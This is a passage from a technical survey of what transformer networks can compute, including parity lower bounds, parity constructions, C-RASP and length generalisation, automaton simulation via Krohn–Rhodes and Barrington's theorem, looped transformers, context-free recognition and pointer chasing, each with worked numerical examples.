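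Each first-layer vector now depends on a bounded number of bits. The same argument, applied to small groups of bits instead of single bits, removes the next layer. Once this has been repeated for every layer, the output depends on at most c bits, where c does not grow with n, and most of the string is still free to vary. Flipping a free bit outside those c changes the parity but not the output.

The bound c grows extremely fast with depth. With H heads, one round of the argument turns c into c(2ᶜkH + 1). Even with one head and k fixed at 10, which is too small for the second round, c goes from 1 to 21 and then to about 440 million. So for a two-layer network, the proof guarantees a mistake only on strings longer than that.

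The argument also requires that the answer remain undetermined after a constant fraction of the symbols is fixed. A hard-attention transformer can easily check that a string contains only ones, because a single zero determines the answer and a head can attend to it.

### The softmax version

Softmax gives every position some weight, so fixing some bits cannot make a head ignore the rest. Hahn's second argument uses smoothness instead. If all attention scores lie between −A and A, the weight on any one position is at most e²ᴬ/(n−1). Flipping a bit changes the vector at its own position by a constant amount, but the change reaches other positions only through attention, which multiplies it by a weight of order 1/n. The feedforward networks increase a difference by at most a constant factor, so after a fixed number of layers the output at the last position changes by only O(1/n).

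Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parities. Their outputs must therefore lie on opposite sides of the decision threshold, yet within O(1/n) of each other. The predicted probability of the correct answer tends to 1/2, and the loss tends to that of a coin toss, one bit per string. The bound relies on these assumptions:

- The numbers of layers and heads, and the weights themselves, stay the same as n grows.
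- Attention scores stay bounded, which requires bounded position vectors.
- Every step outside attention is Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches differences by at most a constant factor.

This does not rule out perfect accuracy, since an output slightly above 1/2 is still a correct answer. Hahn explains that a stronger theorem would be hard to prove because, if softmax transformers could not evaluate Boolean formulas with perfect accuracy, a uniform version of TC0 would be smaller than NC1.

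### A two-layer transformer for parity, on five bits

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a softmax transformer with two layers and two heads that recognises parity at every length. The model adds a classification token at position 0, so the string 10110, which has k = 3 ones, takes up n = 6 positions. Each position i stores its symbol, the fraction i/n, and a number that is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones.

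In the first layer, one head attends equally to all positions. Averaging the indicator for "this symbol is 1" gives k/n = 3/6, and averaging the indicator for the classification token gives 1/n = 1/6. The feedforward network at position i then computes

ReLU((k−i−1)/n) − 2ReLU((k−i)/n) + ReLU((k−i+1)/n),

which is 1/n if i = k and 0 otherwise. Here only position 3 gets a nonzero value, 1/6. The network has turned the number of ones into a position, and every position already stores whether it is odd or even.

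In the second layer, the classification token reads this value with two heads. The first head favours odd positions, giving each a weight of 0.294 and each even position 0.040. The second head has these weights reversed and subtracts its result. The output is

s = (0.294 − 0.040)/6 = 0.042.

A positive s means an odd number of ones, and a sigmoid turns s = 0.042 into a probability of 0.511 that the number is odd. For 10100, which has two ones, s is −0.042 and the probability is 0.489. For even n, s = ±2·tanh(c)/n², where the constant c (1 in this example) sets how strongly the heads favour one kind of position. At n = 1,000, the magnitude of s is about 0.0000015. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 symbols and found no errors, but without layer normalisation its loss approached one bit per string with increasing length, as Hahn's lemma requires.

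Layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by √(variance + ε), restores the margin when ε = 0. Chiang and Cholak store every number together with its negative, so the mean is always zero, and add a layer that clears everything except s and −s. Normalisation then rescales this 18-entry vector to unit variance, which turns s into exactly 3 or −3 however small it is, and the output layer can scale it up further. This step is not Lipschitz, because it stretches tiny differences without limit, so Hahn's lemma no longer applies. Real implementations set ε to a small positive number such as 0.00001 to avoid dividing by zero. Normalisation would then turn 0.0000015 into only about 0.0005, so the margin still vanishes as n grows.

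Chiang and Cholak also removed the bound on attention scores by multiplying them by log n. They tested this on the simpler task of recognising strings that start with a 1. After training on short strings, ordinary transformers did poorly on strings of length 1,000, while the scaled ones solved the task perfectly. On English–Vietnamese translation, they trained models on sentences of at most 20 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Scaling raised the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4.

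### Position vectors that do not depend on the length

The fraction i/n is inconvenient because position vectors that use it must change with the input length. A network could recover 1/n by averaging, but it would then have to multiply 1/n by i, and ReLU networks can't multiply two arbitrary numbers exactly. The construction in *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) avoids this multiplication but uses a third layer.

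They first show that uniform attention can compute any function f(n) of the length. If position i stores i·f(i) − (i−1)·f(i−1), the sum over n positions collapses to n·f(n), and the average is f(n). The first layer uses this to compute ln n. In the second layer, positions holding a 1 get weight 1 and positions holding a 0 get weight α/n, with α = 1/100. The weighted average of the bits is then

γ = 1/(1 + α/k − α/n) ≈ 1 − α/k + α/n.

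The count k now appears in a separate term, which a network can compare with a stored α/i by adding and subtracting. The network computes a score at each position i that is close to zero if i = k and further below zero otherwise. For 10110 without a classification token, n = 5 and γ = 0.99867. The score is −0.00001 at position 3, −0.00084 at position 4 and −0.00164 at position 2. The third layer multiplies these scores by a large number, say 10,000, and uses the results as attention scores. Nearly all the attention goes to position 3, so the weighted average of (−1)ⁱ is close to −1, which indicates odd parity.

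Attention scores now grow with n, so this construction drops the second assumption on the list above. The average in the last layer is within 1/3 of +1 or −1 at every length. But a final patch for the all-zero string makes the margin small again, leaving the output only 1/(2n) from the threshold for a string with a single 1.

The construction has two practical drawbacks. Every position needs access to the whole input, which rules out decoders, and there is no bound on the size of the position values. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) removes both drawbacks by adding a fourth layer. Only the last position attends, and in a decoder its position vector already encodes n. The position values grow only polynomially with i. The paper also describes a two-layer, hard-attention construction that Andy Yang and others published in 2025.

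| Construction | Layers | Position information | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | Depends on n | Full view of the input |
| Andy Yang and others | 2 | Start symbol only | Hard attention, ε = 0 |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer | 3 | Independent of n, no growth bound | Full view of the input |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | Independent of n, polynomial growth | None of the above |

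Polynomial growth still requires high numerical precision. In the four-layer network, the terms that make up the winning attention score are of order n¹⁰/k, while its lead over the runner-up is of order n¹⁰/k⁴, smaller by a factor of k³. With k = 100 ones, the arithmetic must therefore be accurate to about one part in a million or better.

### Why training misses these solutions

Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same numbers of layers and heads and the same position vectors as their own solution. None learned parity, and none of the other settings they tried helped. To see why, they started from the correct network and varied the one weight that computes k/n, whose correct value is 1. As the weight moved away from 1, the loss oscillated rapidly between good and bad values. This happens because a network with weight w marks the position closest to w·k. If k = 100, it marks position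 101 at w = 1.01, which gives the wrong answer, and position 102 at w = 1.02, which gives the right one. Gradient descent has almost no slope to follow towards w = 1. Intermediate targets can get around this, as they did in London and Kanade's pause-token experiment.

### One layer is not enough

Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved in the same paper that no single-layer transformer can compute parity at every length. Each head's output at the last position is a ratio of two expressions that are linear in the bits. A feedforward network of fixed size then decides the answer, which amounts to checking a fixed number of polynomial inequalities of bounded degree. By a theorem of Daniel Kane, flipping one bit of a random n-bit input changes the outcome of such a check at only about √n positions on average, up to logarithmic factors, whereas it changes parity at all n. The proof allows unlimited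 precision and any position vectors, so two layers is the exact minimum.

The fixed size matters because, if the feedforward network may grow with n, one head can compute k/n and the sawtooth network from the first section can compute parity from it. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, quantified the trade-off between the number of heads and the size of the feedforward network. If a rational function (a ratio of polynomials) of degree p processes the output of h heads, then h·p must be at least n/4. For ReLU networks of constant depth ℓ and width m, h·mˡ must be at least n, up to logarithmic factors, unless the margin shrinks faster than polynomially in n.

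With no feedforward network at all, the answer is exact: parity of m bits needs m heads, as Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, proved. The case of one head and two bits shows the idea. The head's denominator is positive, so only its numerator affects the decision, and this has the form F = r + g(x₁) + h(x₂). Therefore

F(0,0) − F(0,1) − F(1,0) + F(1,1) = 0.

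Suppose the network answers "odd" when F is negative. To compute parity, F(0,0) and F(1,1) must be at least zero and F(0,1) and F(1,0) must be negative, so F(0,0) − F(0,1) − F(1,0) + F(1,1) must be positive. With m heads, clearing the denominators gives products of m factors, and each factor depends on at most one bit. With m + 1 bits, every product misses at least one bit, so the corresponding alternating sum again cancels to zero.

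Two heads are enough to compute the parity of two bits. They can produce (4k + 19)/(k + 1) − 35/(k + 2), where k is the number of ones. This equals 1.5, −0.17 and 0.25 for k = 0, 1 and 2, so the sign alternates with k, as parity requires. The lower bound holds for vectors of any length, even with unlimited precision.

### Linear comparisons and C-RASP

Most counting tasks other than parity compare counts with each other, and attention handles these more naturally. Averaging over i positions divides every count by i, which does not change the result of a comparison such as "more a's than b's".

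C-RASP captures this kind of computation. Each line of a program is a statement that is true or false at each position. The expression #[φ] counts the positions so far where φ is true. A line may compare a weighted sum of such counts with a whole number, or combine earlier lines with "and", "or" and "not". The program accepts a string if its last line is true at the last position. Majority is #a − #b ≥ 1. If a is an opening bracket and b a closing one, a program can check that brackets are balanced and nested at most four deep by requiring 0 ≤ #a − #b ≤ 4 at every position and #a = #b at the end.

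All these comparisons are linear, since a program can add counts and multiply them by constants but not by one another. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) report in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that every earlier construction for comparing counts shared this limit. They study counting properties, which depend only on how many times each symbol occurs. They prove that the only counting properties C-RASP and a larger logic containing it can express are those built from linear inequalities and conditions on remainders. But for any polynomial in the counts, some softmax transformer can check whether the polynomial is positive, without position vectors or masking.

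### Multiplying counts by averaging

Sälzer and colleagues form products one factor at a time. If v is 0 or 1 and u lies between 0 and 1, then ReLU(u − (1 − v)) equals u·v. Each position can therefore keep a number u if it holds an *a* and replace it with 0 otherwise. If u is the same at all N positions, averaging the results over them gives u·(#a)/N, where #a is the number of *a*s.

Suppose the task is to decide whether #b ≤ (#a)² for a string with 3 a's and 8 b's. The model adds an end marker, so N = 12. For whole numbers the condition is the same as (#a)² − #b + 1 > 0. All terms must have the same degree, so that dividing by N² affects them equally. The marker occurs exactly once, so its count m = 1 can fill the gaps:

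(#a)² − #b·m + m² > 0.

The first attention layer computes the averages 3/12, 8/12 and 1/12. In the second layer,

- the positions holding an *a* keep 3/12, and the average is 3 · (3/12)/12 = 9/144;
- the marker keeps 8/12, and the average is 8/144;
- the marker keeps 1/12, and the average is 1/144.

The final network computes 9/144 − 8/144 + 1/144 = 2/144, which is positive, so the model accepts. With 10 b's the sum would be (9 − 10 + 1)/196 = 0, and the model would reject.

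A polynomial of degree d needs at most d attention layers. These networks are always correct, but their margin can shrink to 1/Nᵈ as inputs grow, much as it shrinks in Chiang and Cholak's first network for parity. Every head attends uniformly, so softmax and average hard attention behave identically in them.

Transformers with average hard attention and no position vectors or masking recognise exactly the semialgebraic counting properties, which are the combinations by "and", "or" and "not" of polynomial inequalities in the symbol counts. Without position information, all positions with the same symbol hold the same vector at every layer. There are only finitely many combinations of which symbols tie for the highest score and which ReLUs are switched on, and each can be written as a set of polynomial inequalities.

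Parity is not in this class. On strings made only of a's, a polynomial condition depends only on the string's length, and it is either always true or always false once the string is long enough, whereas parity keeps alternating as the length grows. It is unknown whether softmax transformers with masking can express counting properties beyond the semialgebraic ones.

The construction by Sälzer and colleagues also implies that no algorithm can decide, from a transformer's weights, whether it accepts any string at all. For any polynomial equation with integer coefficients, the construction gives a transformer that accepts exactly the strings whose symbol counts solve the equation, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no algorithm can decide whether such an equation has a solution in whole numbers. Two attention layers are enough, because extra symbols can break an equation into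 quadratic ones. For example, y = x⁴ becomes u = x² and y = u². With one layer of average hard attention and no position vectors, a transformer can express only linear conditions on the counts, and the question is decidable. It is open for one layer of softmax attention.

### Training on polynomial comparisons

Sälzer and colleagues trained softmax transformers without position vectors to decide whether #b ≤ (#a)ᵏ, for k from 1 to 5. The training strings had up to 500 symbols. Accuracy was 99% on new strings of the same lengths and 94% to 97% on strings of 501 to 1,000 symbols. They conclude that transformers can efficiently learn tasks outside C-RASP.

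This evidence is weaker than it looks. For k = 5, four a's allow 1,024 b's, so every string of up to 1,000 symbols with at least four a's belongs to the language. A model only has to recognise the few cases with fewer a's, and never has to compute a fifth power. The case k = 2 is a fairer test, and its accuracy on longer strings was 94%, against 95% for the linear case.

A second experiment used strings of m a's, then n b's, then mⁱnʲ c's. With i = j = 3, only sixteen such strings have at most 500 symbols, and only seven have between 501 and 1,000. Accuracy on the longer strings was 85% for this choice of i and j and between 93% and 99% for the other four.

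### C-RASP and generalisation to longer inputs

Both theory and experiments support using C-RASP to predict length generalisation. In 2024 Hattie Zhou and others conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short program in RASP-L, a related programming language. In 2025 Xinting Huang and others used C-RASP to make the conjecture precise and proved that an idealised learning procedure generalises on every language C-RASP can define.

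The largest experiment on this question covers 125 regular languages. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, trained small GPT-2 models to track the state of a finite automaton on strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training lengths on languages in C-RASP, but collapsed soon after the training lengths on the others.

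For each language, they chose the model size that did best on the longest strings, and their main plot shows the best of up to five successful runs. This favours generalisation, so the failures outside C-RASP are more convincing than the successes inside it. The models had no position vectors, which all the softmax constructions for parity need. The test also covered only regular languages, which cannot express polynomial comparisons. The results therefore do not contradict Sälzer and colleagues, or the trained models of Altabaa and colleagues that succeeded without a short C-RASP program.

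The language of strings made of the blocks *ab* and *bbaa* is in C-RASP, but the similar language made of *ab* and *aabb* is not. Let the height be #a − #b. In the first language, every trip below height zero takes the same four steps in the same order (down, down, up, up), so a program can count each kind of step and require the counts to stay consistent with that order. In the second, *ab* goes up once and *aabb* goes up twice. Many earlier *ab* blocks make the constraints on the counts too loose for a program to determine whether the current block has already gone up twice.

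Yang and colleagues use algebra to give the first general method for deciding whether a regular language is in C-RASP. They show that the regular languages in C-RASP are exactly those that can be built by chaining bounded-depth bracket languages, where each stage may depend on the states of earlier ones. An algorithm can check this in time polynomial in the size of the language's syntactic monoid, which is the set of distinct effects that strings can have on the language's smallest automaton.

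There is also a test that often works by hand. Every regular language in C-RASP satisfies

(xy^ω)^ω x = (xy^ω)^ω

for all strings x and y. The symbol ω means "repeated often enough that doubling the number of repetitions has no further effect", and the equals sign means that swapping one side for the other never changes whether a longer string belongs to the language. For parity, let x be 1 and y the empty string. The right side is then an even number of ones and the left side has one more, so parity is not in C-RASP.

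For the language of *ab* and *aabb* blocks, take x = *ab* and y = *ba*. After an initial *a*, the right side leaves the automaton in a state from which *abb* completes a block. The left side adds another *ab*, after which *abb* is no longer allowed. With a single repetition, the right side gives *aabbaabb*, which is in the language, and the left side gives *aabbaababb*, which is not. The test can only rule languages out, because some languages outside C-RASP also satisfy the equation.

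A guarantee of generalisation also leaves open how long the training strings must be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from a limit on the size of the C-RASP program, even for programs of depth two. If one could compute such a length, one could decide whether two programs define the same language by comparing them on all strings up to that length. One could then also decide whether a program accepts any string at all, which is again Matiyasevich's problem, since C-RASP can encode x·y = z by using the order of the symbols. Programs of depth one are easier. For example, strings of length quadratic in the largest constant the program may use are enough to learn majority. For the fragment of C-RASP that matches transformers with fixed precision, the sufficient length is exponential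 in the size of the program, and some programs need strings that long.

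## Simulating finite automata in fewer layers than steps

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed set of states Q. A transition function δ gives each new state from the previous state and the current symbol:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ).

A finite automaton with two states can compute parity, for example. Each state depends on the one before it, so the obvious transformer uses one layer per symbol, or T layers for T symbols. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) showed that about log₂ T layers are enough for every finite automaton, and that for many automata the number of layers need not grow with T. They call these shallower solutions shortcuts.

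### A tree of compositions

An example automaton has states 0, 1 and 2. The symbol *a* adds 1 to the state, except that 2 goes back to 0, and the symbol *b* swaps states 1 and 2. Starting from state 0, the automaton reads *abaabaab* and passes through the states 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2.

Each symbol is also a function from states to states. If we list where 0, 1 and 2 go, *a* is [1 2 0] and *b* is [0 2 1]. Applying one function after another gives a third function, which depends on the order, since *a* then *b* is [2 1 0] while *b* then *a* is [1 0 2]. Composition is associative, so the grouping doesn't change the result, and a network can compose neighbouring pairs in parallel, then pairs of pairs, and so on.

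| Layer | Functions |
|---|---|
| 1 | *ab* = [2 1 0], *aa* = [2 0 1], *ba* = [1 0 2], *ab* = [2 1 0] |
| 2 | *abaa* = [1 0 2], *baab* = [1 2 0] |
| 3 | *abaabaab* = [2 1 0] |

In the last step, *abaa* sends 0 to 1 and *baab* sends 1 to 2, so the whole string sends 0 to 2, as before. A string of eight symbols takes three layers, and a string of a thousand takes ten. But the network must compute where every starting state leads, although the automaton starts in only one.

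The tree gives only the final state. To get the state at every position, Liu and colleagues have position t in layer l fetch the function stored at position t − 2^(l−1) and compose it with its own. Position 8, for example, fetches from positions 7, 6 and 4 in layers 1, 2 and 3. After layer l, each position holds the composition of the functions for the last 2ˡ symbols. Early positions fetch from T padding positions in front of the input, which hold the function that sends every state to the starting state.

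The feedforward network composes the functions. With three states there are 27 functions, so a lookup table for pairs of functions would have 729 rows. If each function is instead stored as a list of |Q| numbers, the network needs only on the order of |Q|² neurons. The construction uses ⌈log₂ T⌉ layers, two heads and vectors of 2|Q| + 2 numbers. However, each input length has its own network, because the position vectors depend on T and the attention weights must grow with T for softmax to pick out a single position.

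### Constant depth from counting

The three-state automaton can be simulated without the tree, because swapping 1 and 2 is the same as multiplying the state by −1 modulo 3. Each *a* therefore contributes +1 to the final state if an even number of *b*'s follow it, and −1 otherwise. For *abaabaab* the sum is −1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which is 2 modulo 3.

Two rounds of counting can compute this. In the first round, each position finds the parity of the *b*'s so far. In the second, the last position counts the *a*'s with even parity, subtracts those with odd parity, changes the sign if the total number of *b*'s is odd, and reduces the result modulo 3. In this example, the subtraction gives 3 − 2 = 1, and the three *b*'s turn it into −1. The depth stays the same for any T, although the feedforward network in Liu and colleagues' construction needs a number of neurons proportional to T to take remainders.

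The Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965 shows how far this idea extends. It states that a chain of simpler automata can simulate any finite automaton, where each one reads the input and the states of those before it. In the example, the counter modulo 3 reads the parity of the *b*'s. Two kinds of component are enough:

- A flip-flop remembers which of two symbols came most recently. An attention head can do this by attending to the latest one.
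- A simple group is a set of reversible functions, closed under composition and undoing, that does not break down into smaller groups. The most basic ones are counters modulo a prime number, which a head can implement by averaging and the feedforward network by taking a remainder.

An automaton is solvable if the only simple groups in its decomposition are counters modulo primes. The length of this decomposition depends on the number of states but not on the input length T, so Liu and colleagues can simulate every solvable automaton with a transformer of constant depth.

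The depth of the general construction grows roughly as |Q|² log |Q|, and the bound on its feedforward width is doubly exponential in |Q|. "Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" gives a much better construction for one family of automata, which track a walker in a corridor of n cells. Each input symbol means "step left" or "step right", and a step into a wall has no effect. Two layers are enough for every n if the network may also use max-pooling. The first layer adds up the steps as if there were no walls. The second finds the last time the walker was at either end of the corridor, and the walker's current position follows from that end and the steps taken since.

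### Barrington's theorem

The smallest simple group that is not a counter is A₅, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects, which are those that an even number of swaps can produce. It is a subgroup of S₅, the group of all 120 permutations. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) gives an everyday example of tracking permutations like these, which is working out which item is in which slot after a series of moves.

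David Barrington proved in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. For every problem in NC1, there is a list of permutations of polynomial length, each chosen by a single input bit, whose composition gives the answer. The proof turns logic gates into permutations. A true value becomes a cycle through all five objects, and a false value becomes the identity, which moves nothing. For an AND gate with inputs x and y, the list applies the permutation for x, then the one for y, then undoes x, then undoes y. If either input is false, its two permutations do nothing and the other two cancel, which leaves the identity. If both are true, the result depends on the two cycles. Take

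x: 1→2→3→4→5→1 and y: 1→3→5→4→2→1.

The four steps then give 1→3→2→5→4→1, which is again a cycle through all five objects, so it can serve as the input to the next gate. Appending an inverse cycle to a list turns true into false and false into true, so NOT adds almost nothing to the list's length, and OR follows from AND and NOT. Each level of gates makes the list four times as long, so a circuit of logarithmic depth gives a list of polynomial length.

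The same trick fails for the three-state automaton. Applying x, applying y, undoing x and then undoing y always gives a rotation of the three states. Rotations can be done in any order, so applying the trick to two of them always gives the identity, and the output of nested AND gates no longer depends on their inputs. This happens after some fixed number of levels in any solvable group, but it need not happen at any depth in A₅.

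A constant-depth transformer that composed permutations of five objects would thus give constant-depth threshold circuits for all of NC1. Liu and colleagues conclude that no transformer with constant depth, polynomial width and logarithmic precision can simulate a non-solvable automaton at every length unless TC0 equals NC1, which most theorists doubt. They say the smallest such automaton has 60 states, one for each even permutation of the five objects. But five states are enough if the automaton tracks only one object's position, because a cycle through all five objects moves that object and the identity doesn't.

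The obstacle also applies to circuits that only need to be right some of the time. Assuming a version of the same conjecture, *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives the highest rate at which shallow circuits can correctly compute the product of a list of group elements. For A₅ they can do essentially no better than guessing, which succeeds one time in 60. For S₅ they can determine whether the product is even or odd, which improves the chance of guessing correctly from one in 120 to one in 60. For solvable groups they can succeed every time.

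### What trained models learned

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, including counters modulo 2 to 8, two corridors, brackets with limited nesting, and several groups of permutations. Each model was given random strings of 100 symbols and had to output the automaton's state at every position. For every automaton, there was a depth at which the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of the states right on new strings of the same length.

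| Automaton | Solvable | Fewest layers with over 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor of 9 cells | Yes | 2 |
| Symmetries of a square | Yes | 3 |
| Quaternion group (8 elements) | Yes | 6 |
| A₄, even permutations of 4 objects | Yes | 10 |
| S₄, all permutations of 4 objects | Yes | 13 |
| A₅, even permutations of 5 objects | No | 7 |
| S₅, all permutations of 5 objects | No | 13 |

These results do not match the division between solvable and non-solvable automata. A₅ took fewer layers than A₄, although A₄ has a constant-depth solution and A₅ presumably has none. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger group may have been easier to learn because its labels carry more information. Strings of 100 symbols are also too short to distinguish constant depth from logarithmic depth, because the composition tree needs only seven layers at that length and the Krohn–Rhodes solution may need more.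 Typical runs were much worse than the best ones. With two layers, the best run on parity scored 99.8% and the median run 83%.

Liu and colleagues saw signs of one of their constructions in a model trained on the corridor, though they did not claim that the models had found any of them. Some heads in the first layer averaged over all earlier positions, and some in the last layer attended to the latest visit to a wall.

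The learned shortcuts generalised poorly to inputs unlike the training data. For parity, Liu and colleagues trained models on 40-bit strings in which half the bits were ones on average, then tested them on strings with 5% to 95% ones. Accuracy dropped sharply as the share moved away from one half and was lowest for counts of ones that were rare in training, as would happen if a model counted the ones and had memorised which counts are odd. Accuracy also fell on strings longer than 40 bits. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training helped but did not fix the problem. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a stored state at every symbol, was perfect on all of these tests. So was a transformer that wrote down each state before reading the next symbol and had a built-in preference for attending to recent positions. However, that transformer took a step for every symbol, so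 it was no longer a shortcut.

Later work on C-RASP gives a reason to expect such failures. Yang and colleagues point out that C-RASP can express neither the flip-flop nor any counter modulo a prime. These two components make constant depth possible, but transformers tend not to extend functions outside C-RASP to longer strings.

### One set of weights for all lengths

Liu and colleagues' tree needs different weights for each T, has no residual connections (the step that adds a layer's output to its input), and relies on special position vectors. Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) removes all three restrictions. For every regular language, it constructs one looped transformer that recognises the language at every length n. The model repeats a block of 8 layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and then runs 9 final layers. It uses masked attention and no padding, only an end marker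 after the input.

Every position starts active and holds the function of its own symbol. In each repetition, every second active position composes its function with that of the active position before it, and the others become inactive. After l repetitions, each active position holds the composition of a block of 2ˡ symbols. If n is not a power of two, some blocks have no partner, and the end marker collects their functions so that none are lost.

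Most of the eight layers only decide which positions stay active, by counting the active positions so far and checking whether the count is even. The weights are the same in every repetition, so the model can't have a separate rule for each one. If the weights may differ between layers, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for every regular language on strings of up to 64 symbols, and 80 layers are enough on strings of up to about 262,000. These depths are sufficient but not necessary, and Liu and colleagues' construction needs only one layer for each doubling of the length.

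Merrill and Sabharwal also measured how much depth trained models use. They trained ordinary, non-looped transformers on 100 million lists of A₅ permutations, of lengths up to 1,024, and recorded the last position at which each model was still at least 95% accurate. For models with 6 to 24 layers, the best runs fitted

number of layers = 4.8 · log₂ n − 15.8.

Each doubling of the length thus required about five more layers, which is close to the paper's own construction and about five times as many as Liu and colleagues' tree needs. Width helped far less. In six-layer models, doubling the width added only about seven positions. This agrees with the theory that constant-depth models of polynomial width stay inside TC0, although the fit uses only four widths.

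The formula gives 16 layers for 100 permutations, but Liu and colleagues' models needed seven. One likely reason is that their lists for A₅ used only three different permutations, while Merrill and Sabharwal drew from the whole group. The number of layers a task takes in practice therefore depends on details that the theorems don't cover.

In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), a transformer of fixed depth correctly composed lists of up to 6 permutations from S₅ but was at chance from 12 onwards, even with eight times the usual training. The paper treats this as the failure that theory predicts and states that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log n. However, the theorem only rules out a constant number of layers for growing inputs, and the tree construction handles 12 permutations in four layers, so the failure at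 that length more likely comes from training or the size of the model.

### Context-free languages

Context-free languages include balanced brackets with unlimited nesting, and they approximate the syntax of programming languages. A grammar defines each language through rules such as A → BC, which replace one symbol with others. Recognising a string means deciding whether it has a parse tree, which shows how the rules produce it. A finite automaton cannot do this in general because the nesting can be arbitrarily deep, so composing its transition functions in a tree no longer works.

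Merrill and Sabharwal's work on padding already implied that looped transformers with polynomial padding can recognise these languages in about log n repetitions. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) works out how much padding is enough.

The algorithm determines whether a grammar symbol A can produce the part of the string between two positions i and j. It can split this problem at the top rule of the parse tree and repeat the process on both parts, or it can cut the tree in the middle. Splitting only at the top might remove just one symbol at a time if the tree is very lopsided. But every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces of at most about half the size, so with cuts in the middle, about 2 log₂ n rounds are enough. A cut leaves a tree with a hole in it, which is described by four positions, the two ends of the string and the two ends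 of the hole. There are on the order of n⁴ such trees with holes and n² places to cut each one, which gives n⁶ padding tokens.

Fewer tokens are enough if the grammar is unambiguous, meaning that every string has at most one parse tree. Questions about different parts of the string then depend on each other in a tree-like way, and the model can answer them with n³ tokens, although it needs about (log n)² repetitions. If each rule also produces at most one symbol that can be expanded further, as in a grammar for palindromes, n² tokens and log n repetitions are enough.

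| Languages | Repetitions | Padding | Padding if all attention is masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | log n | None | None |
| Boolean formulas in postfix notation | log n | None | None |
| Unambiguous linear context-free | log n | n² | n³ |
| Unambiguous context-free | (log n)² | n³ | n⁴ |
| All context-free | log n | n⁶ | n⁷ |

For a string of 100 symbols, n⁶ is a trillion tokens and n³ is a million. The theorem shows that this much padding is enough but doesn't show that it is necessary. High precision is not necessary, because context-free languages are in AC1 and, by the equivalence that Svete and colleagues proved for looped models, constant precision is enough with polynomial padding.

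Evaluating Boolean formulas such as "(true or false) and true" is as hard as any problem in NC1, but a transformer needs no padding to do it if the input puts each operator after its operands. Each operator then has its own position, which can store the value of its part of the formula.

Jerad and colleagues also trained three kinds of model on six tasks, one with fixed depth, one looped about log n times, and one looped with a number of padding tokens proportional to n. The differences were small. On Boolean formulas in postfix notation, looping raised the best accuracy of five runs from 67% to 75%, and padding added nothing, as the theory predicts. On formulas in the usual notation, the fixed-depth model scored 80%, the looped model 78%, and the looped model with padding 81%. On palindromes the scores were 68%, 67% and 72%. Even on strings of *a*'s followed by equally many *b*'s, a language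 that fixed-depth transformers can express, the fixed-depth model reached only 90%. Most of the errors therefore probably come from training rather than a lack of depth or padding.

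## Following a chain of references: depth, masking and written steps

The transition function of a small automaton fits into the vector at one position. Other tasks give a function as a list of links spread across the input, such as "a points to c" and "c points to f", and the model must find the item k links away from a given one. Finding someone's great-grandmother in a list of each person's mother, for example, takes three links.

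The obvious construction uses one layer per link. The last position holds the current item, and in each layer an attention head fetches the item that the current one points to. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, describe such a head. Every item has a binary code, and keys and queries consist of the code followed by the same code with all its bits flipped. The dot product of a key and a query then counts the bits on which their codes agree, so the matching entry scores at least 1 more than any other. Multiplying the scores by (log n)² gives that entry nearly all the softmax weight.

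### Doubling the length of the jump

In this construction, only the last position follows links. If every position follows links at the same time, about log₂ k layers are enough. Take nine items with the links a→c, b→h, c→f, d→g, e→i, f→b, g→e, h→d and i→a, and let k = 8. Each item's position first stores the item one link away. Then, in each round, it looks up the position of the item it stores and copies the item stored there.

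| Links followed | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | h | f | g | i | b | e | d | a |
| 2 | f | d | b | e | a | h | i | g | c |
| 4 | h | e | d | a | f | g | c | i | b |
| 8 | i | f | a | h | g | c | d | b | e |

Position a starts with c, then copies f from position c, h from position f, and i from position h. Following the links one at a time (a, c, f, b, h, d, g, e, i) gives the same answer but takes eight lookups instead of three. As with the composition trees for automata, the network computes an answer for every starting item, although only one is needed.

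*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a decoder can do this with one head per layer and vectors of constant length. In its version of the task, each symbol points to the symbol that followed its previous occurrence. In the string *baebcabebdea*, the final *a* points to the *b* after the previous *a*, and that *b* points to the *c* after the previous *b*, so the answer for k = 2 is *c*. All links point backwards, so masking doesn't hide any of them.

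For k = 8 the construction has five layers. In the first, each position fetches the symbol before it. In the second, each position finds the latest position whose preceding symbol matches its own symbol, which gives the first link. The last three layers extend the jump to two, four and eight links.

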